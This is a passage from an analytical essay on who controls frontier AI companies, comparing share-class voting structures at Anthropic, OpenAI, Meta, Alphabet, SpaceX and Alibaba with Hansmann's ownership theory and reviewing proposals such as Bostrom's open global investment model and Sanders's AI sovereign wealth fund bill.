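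Individual users overlap most with the people at risk because there are so many of them. If a catastrophe harmed everyone on earth equally, 500 million users would bear about 6 per cent of the harm, and 2.75 billion would bear about a third. A firm they controlled would have more reason to be careful than one controlled by a few thousand investors. But users are also among the most expensive owners, so the theory rejects them even though their interests come closest to the public's. Even with 2.75 billion members, about two-thirds of the harm would fall on people without a vote, including most young children and many of the world's poorest people.

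Hansmann's theory predicts which arrangement costs a firm's patrons least, so even if it is right about all this, it doesn't settle who should control an AI firm. Anyone who thinks workers have a right to a vote regardless of cost could argue that people exposed to serious danger have the same right.

Hansmann's usual answer is that outsiders can already vote for a government that can regulate the firm. That may work for an American worried about an American company. But a Kenyan whose bank collapses after an attack by the company's model can vote only in Kenya, whose government has little power over how the model was built or released.

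## Who holds the votes in the leading AI firms

In each of the six companies below, a person or body with less than half of the equity can choose or nominate most of the directors, or has most of the votes for electing them. Under Hansmann's theory, one would instead expect investors to control frontier AI firms.

| Company | Who has control | Votes or board seats | Share of equity |
|---|---|---|---|
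| Anthropic | Seven founders | About 61% of votes on general matters | About 10% |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | None |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes every director | 26% |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | More than 80% | About 42% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.6% | 13.4% |
| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Just over half | Roughly an eighth |
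| Alibaba | A partnership of senior managers | Nominates a majority of directors | A small minority |

The Alphabet figures are approximate and date from 2025. The other figures are from 2026. The rules of Alibaba's partnership date from the company's New York listing in 2014.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 with five classes of common stock. Only Class A was for sale to the public.

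| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and earlier investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |
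| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's charitable fund | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |

General votes cover most of what shareholders decide, including shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Class F is a single share with a fixed 50.1 per cent of the vote, so doubling the number of Class A shares would halve the vote each of them carries without reducing Class F's. In an ordinary dual-class company, by contrast, a founder's percentage of the votes falls whenever the company sells new voting shares. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that Class A holders generally could not affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

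Anthropic's founders acquired this power late. The first draft of the prospectus had no founder share and left control with the trust, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), in which a lawyer compares seven drafts. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic later asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, and compares the plan to the founder-control structure at the software company Palantir. Anthropic said its structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

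The investors also lost a board seat that they had filled themselves. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), describes the arrangement just before the listing, when holders of voting preferred shares elected one of the seven directors, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Class A and Class F holders now elect three directors together, so the founders' majority fills all three seats.

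### One founder, one vote

Each of the seven founders has one vote in Founder LLC. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that four of them can therefore direct the Class F share. This rule of one member, one vote decides how most of the company's votes are cast, although the company otherwise counts votes by shares.

Financial Express reports that each founder has about 3.2 per cent of Class A after the offering, which comes to 1.6 per cent of all general votes. The seven founders' Class A shares together carry about 11 per cent of the votes, and Class F brings their total to about 61 per cent. Any four founders who agree have 56.5 per cent, counting their own shares, although they own less than 6 per cent of the company. They can therefore outvote the other three founders and all outside shareholders combined.

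One vote each is easier to justify among these seven people than it would be among Anthropic's 5,300 employees. The founders' holdings after the offering range from 237 million to 241 million shares, and all seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. They have worked together since before they left OpenAI. Hansmann would expect a small group with such similar interests to reach decisions easily. But somebody had to decide who belonged to the group, and Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member of Founder LLC.

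If the founders cannot produce a majority, the company counts the Class F votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three against three over a shareholder proposal. If 60 per cent of Class A votes favour the proposal, the company counts 60 per cent of the Class F votes in favour too, and it passes with 60 per cent overall. Three founders who agree with the other shareholders can therefore win by refusing to compromise. A tie is impossible when all seven founders vote yes or no, so public shareholders will probably decide how the Class F votes are counted only if a founder abstains or leaves.

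### When the founders' control ends

The Class F share has no expiry date, but according to Lichtenberg it lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A founder can lose membership by resigning from Anthropic, dying or selling too many shares. The company can also remove a founder for serious misconduct or another "cause". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* adds that "successors" of founders count towards the minimum. If founders can choose their successors freely, their control could continue long after their careers end.

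The founders' control could also survive the loss of nearly all their equity. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98 per cent of their shares and keep a say over the Class F vote. If only three founders remained and all had done this, two of them could direct 50.1 per cent of the votes while owning less than 0.1 per cent of the company. Giving shares to charity on this scale would bring the gap between votes and ownership close to the largest possible for a bare majority.

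When Class F ends, public shareholders will be able to elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The process will be slow because, KSL reports, Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers. The trust would still choose four directors even if one buyer owned every Class A share.

### The trust and its directors

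The Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. In October 2026 it had four: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

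The trustees themselves cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to NDTV Profit, their power is to elect and remove directors. They could choose four directors willing to dismiss him, or replace directors who refused. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the trust opaque and says it can also stop company decisions, but its clearest power in the prospectus is over the board.

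The trust's right to choose four directors gives it a majority only if it fills all four seats. In early October one was empty, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Amodei, break ties, so he and the other two directors chosen by shareholders could outvote the trust's three while the seat stayed empty.

It is also unclear who would decide whether to release a dangerous model. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier said he had not seen an explicit requirement in the prospectus that the board decide such questions. The board has a safety and risk committee, and four directors could presumably order the chief executive to hold a model back. But they would have to learn about the danger in time, and most of what they know about the models will come from the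 people they supervise.

### Could anyone remove the trust's powers?

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the trust agreement. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, argued that outsiders therefore could not tell whether the trust had any real power. If a few large investors could reach the threshold together, they could abolish the trust as soon as it became inconvenient.

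His objection was reasonable, but part of the danger has since lessened. Amazon and Google, the investors people worried about most, hold Class N shares, which carry no general votes. loops found no provision in the pre-listing charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. loops presumed that the trust agreement, which remained private, contained another way to override the trust.

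Since the listing, public investors probably cannot remove the trust's powers on their own. If the required supermajority is a share of general votes, they cannot reach it, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9 per cent. But thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Employees would vote through Class E shares, which carry votes only on special matters. Business Standard describes these votes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. According to thezvi, the class disappears when Class F does, and employees receive its votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more weight to people who have given up more of their claim on profits, which might make them more willing to accept a costly delay. It also favours early employees, who received the most shares.

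If thezvi is right, the trust protects Anthropic's mission from outside investors much better than from the company's own leaders. The trustees' position would be strongest if the founders disagreed among themselves or if staff sided with the trust.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26 per cent of the equity and can appoint and remove every director. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent after the restructuring but could not elect any directors with that stake.

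The foundation's power is simpler than that of Anthropic's trust because no founder share competes with it. California's attorney general also has some influence over the foundation, having agreed, on conditions set out in a memorandum with OpenAI, not to oppose the restructuring. Stokel-Walker reports that the memorandum confirms the foundation's power over directors and lets its Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Californians elect their attorney general, so even those without shares in OpenAI have at least an indirect say in whether it keeps these promises.

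OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates first decides whether a model is safe enough to release. If the committee disagrees, it has to step in. Its independence therefore matters, but many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks the agreement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the foundation mainly handing out grants. But she doubts that directors who sit on both boards can ignore the potential profits. OpenAI has tried to address this by keeping the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, off the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became a foundation director in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

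The foundation's equity creates a conflict even for directors who serve only the foundation. In November 2026, OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. At that price, 26 per cent is worth $325 billion, which the foundation could spend on good causes. If delaying a model reduced OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the foundation would lose $2.6 billion. Anthropic's trust would lose nothing, since its share has no economic rights. (Anthropic has put about 5 per cent of its equity into a separate charitable fund, but as Class N stock without general votes.)

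OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a listing. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it could carry out some of its plans more easily as a private company. In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing safety concerns. OpenAI was also discussing a stake for the US government, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*, but neither side has disclosed what votes would come with it. Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, outsiders will know much less about its share classes than about Anthropic's.

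### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the formal power to do this because they governed the nonprofit that controlled the business. No investor could remove them, and they had no duty to increase profits for shareholders.

Altman returned to OpenAI within five days of the board dismissing him. Most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its main investor, had offered to hire them. Venture capital firms also pressed for his return. Many employees owned valuable equity, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes, and the dismissal seemed likely to destroy much of the value of the company, which was worth more than $80 billion. Most of the directors who had voted to remove Altman then left the board.

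OpenAI's directors could decide who ran the company, but they could not make anyone work there. Suppose a company is worth $80 billion with its staff and $10 billion without them. If nearly all the staff will leave unless the board reverses a decision, the board must either reverse it or control a company worth $10 billion. A board that cared only about its mission might accept that loss if it prevented a disaster. But if the staff went to Microsoft and built the same models there, the board would have destroyed $70 billion of the company's value without preventing much.

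This is strong evidence that staff and investors can defeat a board without having votes, but weaker evidence that they always would. The directors gave little public explanation, so employees had no particular reason to think that Altman's return would be dangerous. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. Staff might have reacted differently if the board had presented evidence that a model was dangerous.

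Anthropic's clients and investors asked that weekend whether the same thing could happen there. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. Unlike OpenAI's directors at the time, Anthropic's directors must consider shareholders' financial interests, which makes a surprise dismissal less likely. But this duty would not help the trust win a similar fight. If four directors chosen by the trust dismissed Amodei, they would face six other founders, staff with valuable shares, and several rivals with money to hire those founders and staff. The founders would also control general shareholder votes.

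### Musk, Zuckerberg and Alphabet's founders

The three American technology groups in the table have no mission guardian. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has the simplest structure. Musk can choose the whole board, and nobody can outvote him. But he also owns a large part of the equity, so he bears a much larger share of the financial cost of a bad decision than Anthropic's founders do.

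At Meta, Zuckerberg is trying to keep control while the company raises money for AI. In October 2026, Meta announced non-voting Class C shares and planned to give shareholders one in January 2027 for each share they already owned. CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* reports that a special committee of the board proposed ending Zuckerberg's extra votes if he died, left or sold much of his stake. He refused, and said he would not support a large equity sale that reduced his voting control.

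Meta says it needs the new shares because AI requires "unprecedented" investment. The numbers suggest that the company could raise the money without them. Zuckerberg has about 341 million shares with ten votes each, or some 3.4 billion votes, and everybody else has about 2.2 billion. Shareholders suing Meta estimate that a fifth of his new shares would be worth nearly $24 billion, which implies a price of about $700 for an ordinary share before the distribution. At that price, a $60 billion sale of ordinary shares, the size of the programme Meta has planned, would lower his share of the votes from 60.6 to about 59.7 per cent. Meta could sell roughly $800 billion of them before he lost his majority. (This ignores shares paid to staff and any fall in the price.)

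The new class makes more difference when Zuckerberg sells his own shares. His high-vote shares become ordinary ones when he sells them, so if he sold half his stake under the present rules, he would have only about 42 per cent of the votes. With one voting and one non-voting share in place of each old one, he could sell half his stake, all of it non-voting, and lose no votes. An agreement with Meta restricts the sale of 80 per cent of the non-voting shares to prevent this. He could sell the other 20 per cent, a tenth of his total stake, immediately.

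Pension funds and other shareholders sued within a week (Rutz, 2026, *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*). By late November there were ten lawsuits, with the Californian teachers' pension fund CalSTRS and the Danish pension company PFA among the lead plaintiffs, according to Fakti.bg's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme*. Meta dropped a similar plan in 2017 after a legal challenge. This time it has agreed not to issue the shares before the end of a trial that begins in April 2027, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*.

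Alphabet completed the same manoeuvre more than a decade ago, when it was still called Google. It announced a non-voting class of shares in 2012, settled the resulting lawsuit and distributed the shares in 2014. It promised compensation if the non-voting shares traded more than 1 per cent below its ordinary voting shares over the first year, and in 2015 it had to pay. Investors evidently put some value on a vote even though Page and Brin could outvote them. The new class has let the founders keep a narrow majority of the votes while the company uses non-voting shares to pay staff and buy other businesses.

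### Alibaba's partners

Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, combines votes by head and votes by share in another way. Shareholders elect the directors, with one vote per ordinary share. But a partnership of senior managers has the exclusive right to nominate a majority of the board, and each partner has one vote in choosing the nominees. If shareholders reject a nominee, the partnership can appoint somebody else until the next annual meeting. Changing these rules requires 95 per cent of the votes cast by shareholders.

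The partnership resembles Founder LLC, but it can admit new members indefinitely, so its control does not depend on a fixed group of founders. Partners must also own shares, though together they hold only a small part of the equity. As in the American companies, investors bought shares knowing that someone else would choose most of the directors.

The Chinese government has less need for votes in Alibaba because its regulators can overrule both the partners and the shareholders on some matters. In 2020, they stopped the listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days before trading was due to begin.

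### The dispute over mission guardians

Fried and Reiter (2026) examine mission guardians that can override investors, a category that includes Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation. The argument for them is that shareholders in a public benefit corporation can normally replace directors who put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic gave this as its reason for creating the trust. It wanted directors to answer partly to people with no financial interest in the company.

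This could help in the earlier example of a release that adds $10 billion to the company's value but has an expected harm of $100 billion. An Anthropic founder with 1.4 per cent of the equity would lose about $140 million by turning it down, while a trustee would lose nothing. Trustees could still misjudge the risk, or want the prestige of overseeing a successful company, but they would have no financial reason to ignore harm to people outside it.

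Investors can reply that trustees with no financial stake may also be careless with investors' money. Suppose instead that the same release carries an expected harm of only $1 billion. The company should go ahead, but trustees who fear blame for an accident might block it anyway. They would bear none of the resulting $10 billion loss, and shareholders could not vote them out. This is a real drawback, although the trustees have shown little sign of being too cautious so far, and critics have complained more often that the trust does too little.

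The trust's membership may be part of the reason. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but doubts that it is an AI safety body. Running a health organisation or a central bank helps prepare someone to supervise a large institution, but not to judge whether a model has hidden dangerous abilities. Specialists would find that easier, but many have worked for an AI company, own shares in one or hope to do so, which would make it harder to find trustees without a financial interest.

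Guardians also need a way to correct their own mistakes. Because the trustees elect their successors, one poor group could follow another for decades. Frazier called the structure "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also noted that the founders helped choose the first trustees, which might preserve Anthropic's original aims or make the trust less independent. Giving shareholders the power to replace the trustees would defeat the purpose of having them. Giving that power to a public official, as California's agreement with OpenAI partly does, would avoid this problem but could let politicians use the guardian for their own ends.

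Publishing the trust agreement would be an easy improvement, because it would let investors and the public see who can overrule the trustees. It might also help the trustees, since staff would be more likely to support them in a dispute like OpenAI's if everyone already knew what powers the trustees had and when they were meant to use them.

### Do investors' weak votes refute the theory?

Some of the theory's predictions have been accurate. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with money and computing but have almost no votes, as the theory predicts for investors whose other businesses give them reasons to exploit the company. None of the six companies gives anyone votes for being a customer or an individual user, or because their work trains the models. The prediction that staff would not get a majority of votes is right about Anthropic's 5,300 employees as a whole, but seven staff members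 do hold a majority through Founder LLC.

The central prediction has done badly. Anthropic's ordinary investors have much of the residual earnings but no real control, so they are barely owners in Hansmann's sense. Passive shareholders in an ordinary company could elect directors if they organised, but Anthropic's Class A holders could not elect even one against the founders' wishes. The founders have control but only about a tenth of the residual earnings, and the trust has control over most of the board but no earnings. No group holds both rights in full, though the theory assumes that one usually will.

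Anthropic and OpenAI are stronger evidence than Meta and Alphabet against the theory that investors need control because AI firms depend on their money. Anthropic and OpenAI do depend on outside money. The founders of Meta and Alphabet took control long before the current spending on AI, and advertising pays for much of that spending.

Hansmann's defenders can answer that investors gave up their votes to get shares they badly wanted. Suppose founder control lowers Anthropic's value by 2 per cent, or $30 billion at its listing price of about $1.5 trillion. The founders own a tenth of the company, so they lose $3 billion and may well think control is worth it. The other shareholders lose $27 billion. Investors who buy at the listing can protect themselves by paying less, but earlier investors cannot. They may still agree to founder control if they fear that the founders would otherwise delay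 the listing or leave.

The history of Anthropic's structure fits this account, since investors' rights shrank as the company's bargaining position improved. In 2023, when the company was much smaller, investors accepted the trust, but with a provision for overriding it. By September 2026, Anthropic had more cash than it could spend quickly and many people wanted its shares, so it could ask for a founder share that outvotes all of them.

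Investors' reactions to later changes are also consistent with this. The Legal 500 notes that the founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, ended up in court after trying to increase their control seven years after listing. Meta's shareholders also went to court, though the lawyer expects Zuckerberg to do better because he already has most of the votes. People who can see the terms when they buy shares may accept weak votes as part of the price, but if a controller later changes those terms, they lose rights they paid for.

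It is also possible that investors think founder control costs them nothing. They may see the founders as the main reason to buy the shares, and Cremers and colleagues found that dual-class companies with young founders were worth more in their early years. Even so, investors would normally want a way to remove the founders if things went wrong. The Class F share gives them no way to do this and has no time limit, and Bebchuk and Kastiel object most to this kind of permanence.

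Hansmann's theory can accommodate all of this if investors' cost of contracting is lower than it looked. It may be, since a founder with $20 billion in shares has good reason not to take reckless risks with the company, and a company that will need more capital has good reason to treat its present investors well. But anyone who estimated these costs before looking at the share classes would probably have rated investors' need for control as high, as the previous section did. Lowering the rating afterwards makes the theory fit the evidence but also makes it less useful for prediction.

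The access explanation can at least be tested. If it is right, investors should get more votes when AI companies are short of money and fewer when shares are scarce, and a frontier AI firm that needed a rescue would have to give up some founder control. If investors put new money into a struggling firm in exchange for shares with no influence, it would be much harder to argue that those who supply capital need votes.

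## Proposals to widen control of AI firms by selling shares or granting membership

Anyone with a brokerage account can now own part of Anthropic, although its founders and its trust still choose all seven directors. Several proposals would give outsiders more say in AI firms. Some would sell shares more widely and keep votes tied to capital. Others would give votes to the public, to the people who supplied training data, or to members who have invested very little.

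### A listed company open to buyers worldwide

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) stays closest to allocating votes by capital. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Bostrom proposes that one or more listed companies develop it under ordinary company law, with shares on sale to buyers worldwide. He thinks today's industry already roughly fits this description, so his proposal is partly an argument against replacing it with a government project.

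In his main example, a single firm called AGI Corp is based in the United States. Individuals, pension funds, charities and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) buy its shares. Foreign governments, including America's rivals, may also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for each country. Shareholders elect the board, and the company pays for computing by selling shares, so it doesn't need public money.

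In Bostrom's illustration, AGI Corp could have three classes of share with the same claim on profits but 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anybody could buy one-vote shares. The other two classes might be open only to citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI, and the 1,000-vote shares might go to founders and other "key parties". Ideally, Bostrom would spread both votes and profits widely. But someone with all the 1,000-vote shares could outvote everyone with one-vote shares while owning only about 0.1 per cent of the company, so a company could follow his model closely and still give ordinary buyers almost no control.

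The American government would regulate AGI Corp. It could forbid the sale of an unsafe product, halt research until the company met security standards, and vet its staff. If it wanted AGI Corp to have a big lead, it could also subsidise the company, hold back competitors and let AGI Corp buy them. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or make foreigners sell their shares.

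Foreign buyers might doubt such promises, so Bostrom suggests ways to deter breaches. AGI Corp could put data centres in several countries, or design them to run only while they keep receiving signed messages from enough foreign governments. If nine governments held the keys and the data centres needed messages from four, at least six governments would have to withhold their messages to shut the data centres down.

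### Would rivals buy shares instead of racing?

Bostrom argues, in part, that courts, investors and officials already know how property rights work, whereas a new international body would take years to set up and might be fragile. He also thinks that if politicians and rich families in many countries own shares, they will resist anyone who tries to seize the company, and that a rival country that can buy shares has less reason to race.

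Suppose AGI is worth $1,000 billion to whoever develops it first, and a rival country could spend $100 billion on its own project for a 30 per cent chance of beating AGI Corp. With no shares in AGI Corp, the country would gain $200 billion on average by racing, after costs. With 20 per cent of the shares, it would get $200 billion by staying out and $340 billion on average by racing, so racing would still bring it an extra $140 billion. The country would need two-thirds of AGI Corp before racing stopped being worthwhile, which is far above Bostrom's limit.

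The example leaves out military advantage, which would make racing more attractive, and the risk of a catastrophe, which would make it less so. Bostrom expects shares to reduce rivalry only slightly for now, but he thinks they could be decisive if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous.

### Buying votes in an unequal world

Selling votes favours the rich, as Bostrom concedes, but he asks whether the realistic alternatives are any fairer. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everybody has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people own all of something in equal parts, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so an American state project would have a coefficient of about 0.96 even if all Americans had equal influence over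 it. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is lower, perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

This is a fair reply to someone who wants the United States to nationalise AI for the sake of equality. But it compares only ownership, and shares with extra votes could make control much more unequal than ownership. Small investors also often hold shares through funds. Bostrom notes that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies that make up the S&P 500. He likens their managers to elected representatives, but savers can only move their money, not vote a manager out.

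Bostrom suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares on behalf of people in poor countries and let them decide democratically how to vote. This would help, though probably not much. At Anthropic's listing price, a 20 per cent stake would cost about $300 billion, more than twice Kenya's annual GDP.

Some critics also object to rewarding the founders and early investors of AI companies, whom they blame for making a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replies that these people invested under the existing rules, which is a reason not to confiscate their gains afterwards. He adds that governments could still tax very large fortunes more heavily.

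The objection about the host government's power is harder to answer. Even if the government respected foreigners' property, it could stop AGI Corp from selling them its best models. If it repeated the order that reportedly made Anthropic switch off its top models in summer 2026, foreign shareholders would keep their claim on the profits but lose access to the technology. Bostrom accepts that rivals would therefore continue their own projects, and argues that they would have even more reason to do so if the American government ran the leading project.

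Anthropic's listing brought the industry closer to Bostrom's model in how it distributes profits but moved it further away in how it distributes votes. A foreign government that bought 20 per cent of Anthropic's Class A shares would have only about 10 per cent of general votes.

### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill would keep votes attached to shares but give the public half of the shares for free. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Altman have also shown interest in a public stake, but that Sanders goes much further by demanding influence over the companies' decisions. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. It will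 lapse in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

The bill would tax companies with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI services, AI data centres, AI computing equipment or advanced robotics. Each would pay in new shares until the government held 50 per cent of every class of shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, so its existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. A company that also had other businesses would first have to separate them from its AI business.

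The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund. Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, proposes paying out 5 per cent of the fund's value each year. That would be $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for every American.

It is unclear where the cash would come from. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are not profitable, and reports that Sanders, asked about this, said "We will see what happens." At its listing price, Anthropic would have to pay about $75 billion a year in dividends for the fund to earn 5 per cent on its half, because the other shareholders would receive as much as the fund. The bill would not require the fund to sell shares, but it could do so to raise cash. Selling a twentieth of its holding every year would reduce the public's stake from 50 to about 30 per cent within a decade, and its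 votes would fall too.

Raising money would also cost companies more. Whenever a company issued new shares, including shares for its staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose the fund already owns half of a company worth $900 billion. If the company sold new shares for $100 billion, it would have to give the fund another $100 billion in shares. The company would then be worth $1 trillion. The fund would own $500 billion of that, the new investors $100 billion, and the earlier private owners $400 billion, down from $450 billion. Those owners would lose 50 cents for every dollar the company raised, so they would have good reason to prefer borrowing.

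### Seven people with half the votes

Under the bill, seven commissioners would cast all the public's votes, and citizens would not vote on anything the fund did. The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by the leaders of the two houses of Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them. At most four could belong to the same party. They would serve five-year terms, could not own shares in AI companies and would have to publish how they voted.

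The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court struck down the same protection for the head of a consumer finance agency in 2020, so the commissioners might be less independent than the bill intends.

Before introducing the bill, Sanders promised in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the government would have equal representation on each company's board. The bill would go further by directing the commissioners to win as many seats as their shares allow. Half the votes can easily be enough to win every seat. If the commissioners have 50 of a company's 100 votes and only 40 of the other 50 are cast, the commissioners' candidates win every seat by 50 to 40 under Delaware's default rule.

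Anthropic would probably be different because its other voters are well organised. The tax would apply to every class of share, including the founders' Class F and the trust's Class T. If the government and the existing holders split each class's votes equally, the commissioners would have half the votes for all seven seats. They could block the founders and the trust but not outvote them.

Directors chosen by the commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this reduced profits. They could therefore refuse the release in the earlier example, which adds $10 billion to a company's value and causes $100 billion of expected harm to others. If the harm fell on countries in proportion to their output, refusing would also make financial sense for Americans as a whole, because the fund would gain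 $5 billion from the release while Americans would bear about $26 billion of the harm. If most of the victims lived in poor countries, the commissioners would have less reason to protect them.

American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argues that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives and slow innovation. A fund that owned half of several competitors could weaken competition between them. If a price cut brought Anthropic $1 billion in extra profit and cost OpenAI $1.5 billion, Anthropic's other shareholders would favour it, but the fund would lose $250 million overall.

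To prevent this, the bill forbids the commissioners to use their votes to coordinate competitors. That would protect customers, but it might also stop the commissioners from making all the leading companies pause together, which could be a common owner's most useful contribution to safety.

### Shares for people who supplied the data

In 2021, a few months after Anthropic was founded, its leaders discussed an internal memo about paying the people whose work trains AI. The memo became public as evidence in a copyright lawsuit. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) uses it to argue for what the organisation calls data equity. The memo's author, whose identity is unknown, suggested treating a trained model as a kind of company in which contributors hold shares in proportion to what they put in. Amodei took the idea seriously enough to comment on it in the margin, but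 RadicalxChange says no AI company has built or publicly proposed such a scheme.

RadicalxChange blames competition for this, since a company that paid for its data would be at a disadvantage against rivals that took theirs for free. It wants an exemption from competition law so that writers, artists and other contributors can bargain with AI companies as a group, with binding arbitration if talks fail. American farmers' cooperatives have had a similar exemption since 1922.

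Someone would then have to estimate what each contribution was worth. One precise method, the Shapley value, averages how much a person's data improves the model across every possible combination of other contributors. Thirty contributors can form more than a billion combinations, and an exact calculation would need a trained model for each. RadicalxChange prefers a rougher method from Glen Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez. It would set the total for all contributors by measuring how performance improves with more data, then divide that total according to each source's share of the developer's training mix. If the total was $2 billion and books made up 15 per cent of the mix, authors would share $300 million.

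This seems workable, although developers choose the mix and would have a reason to use less of whatever cost them most. But it would do little to widen control, because RadicalxChange concentrates on who should receive the profits, and shares in a model need not give holders a vote for the directors of the company that runs it.

RadicalxChange also wants society as a whole to own part of AI, but it opposes giving each citizen shares. When Russia did this with state companies in the 1990s, well-connected people quickly bought up the shares at low prices and became oligarchs. Bostrom relies on people being able to trade their shares, whereas RadicalxChange would place the public's stake in an institution that could not easily sell it.

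One version would use prices as well as votes. A public trust would own the most capable models and license companies to run them. Each company would declare the value of its licence, pay a yearly fee based on that value and have to sell the licence to any approved operator willing to pay the declared price. If the fee were 5 per cent and a licence were worth $100 billion, a company that declared the full value would pay $5 billion a year. Declaring $60 billion instead would save it $2 billion a year, but it would risk losing $40 billion if another operator bought the licence.

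RadicalxChange admits that the highest bidder would probably be whoever could profit most from the model, which may be what the public wants to restrain. The trust would therefore have to decide which uses to allow, and somebody would still have to choose the people who run the trust.

### Extra voters alongside investors

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* offers several options for keeping investors while giving other groups a formal role. One is to give staff shares with extra votes. Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, created employee shares with ten votes each when it went public in 2021, and the Collective Intelligence Project expects Ginkgo's employees to gain majority control over time. Staff get these votes by working for the company, which can still raise money by selling ordinary shares. But founders are employees too, so they can keep most of the votes.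 The Collective Intelligence Project also warns that staff with a lot of money at stake cannot always be relied on to serve the public.

Another option is a council of experts and members of the public, with rotating membership. It could have a seat on the company's board, or decide contentious questions under a contract with the company. If the council held one of seven board seats, its director could not win a vote alone but would break any tie among the other six.

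An outside organisation could also hold a golden share, which carries a veto over particular decisions, such as abandoning the company's stated mission. The company could sell as many ordinary shares as it liked without weakening this veto. A golden share is therefore easier to keep than a voting majority when the company raises a lot of money. However, its holder can only block decisions, so it could stop a sale of the company but could not make the company spend more on safety.

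### Cooperatives that build AI

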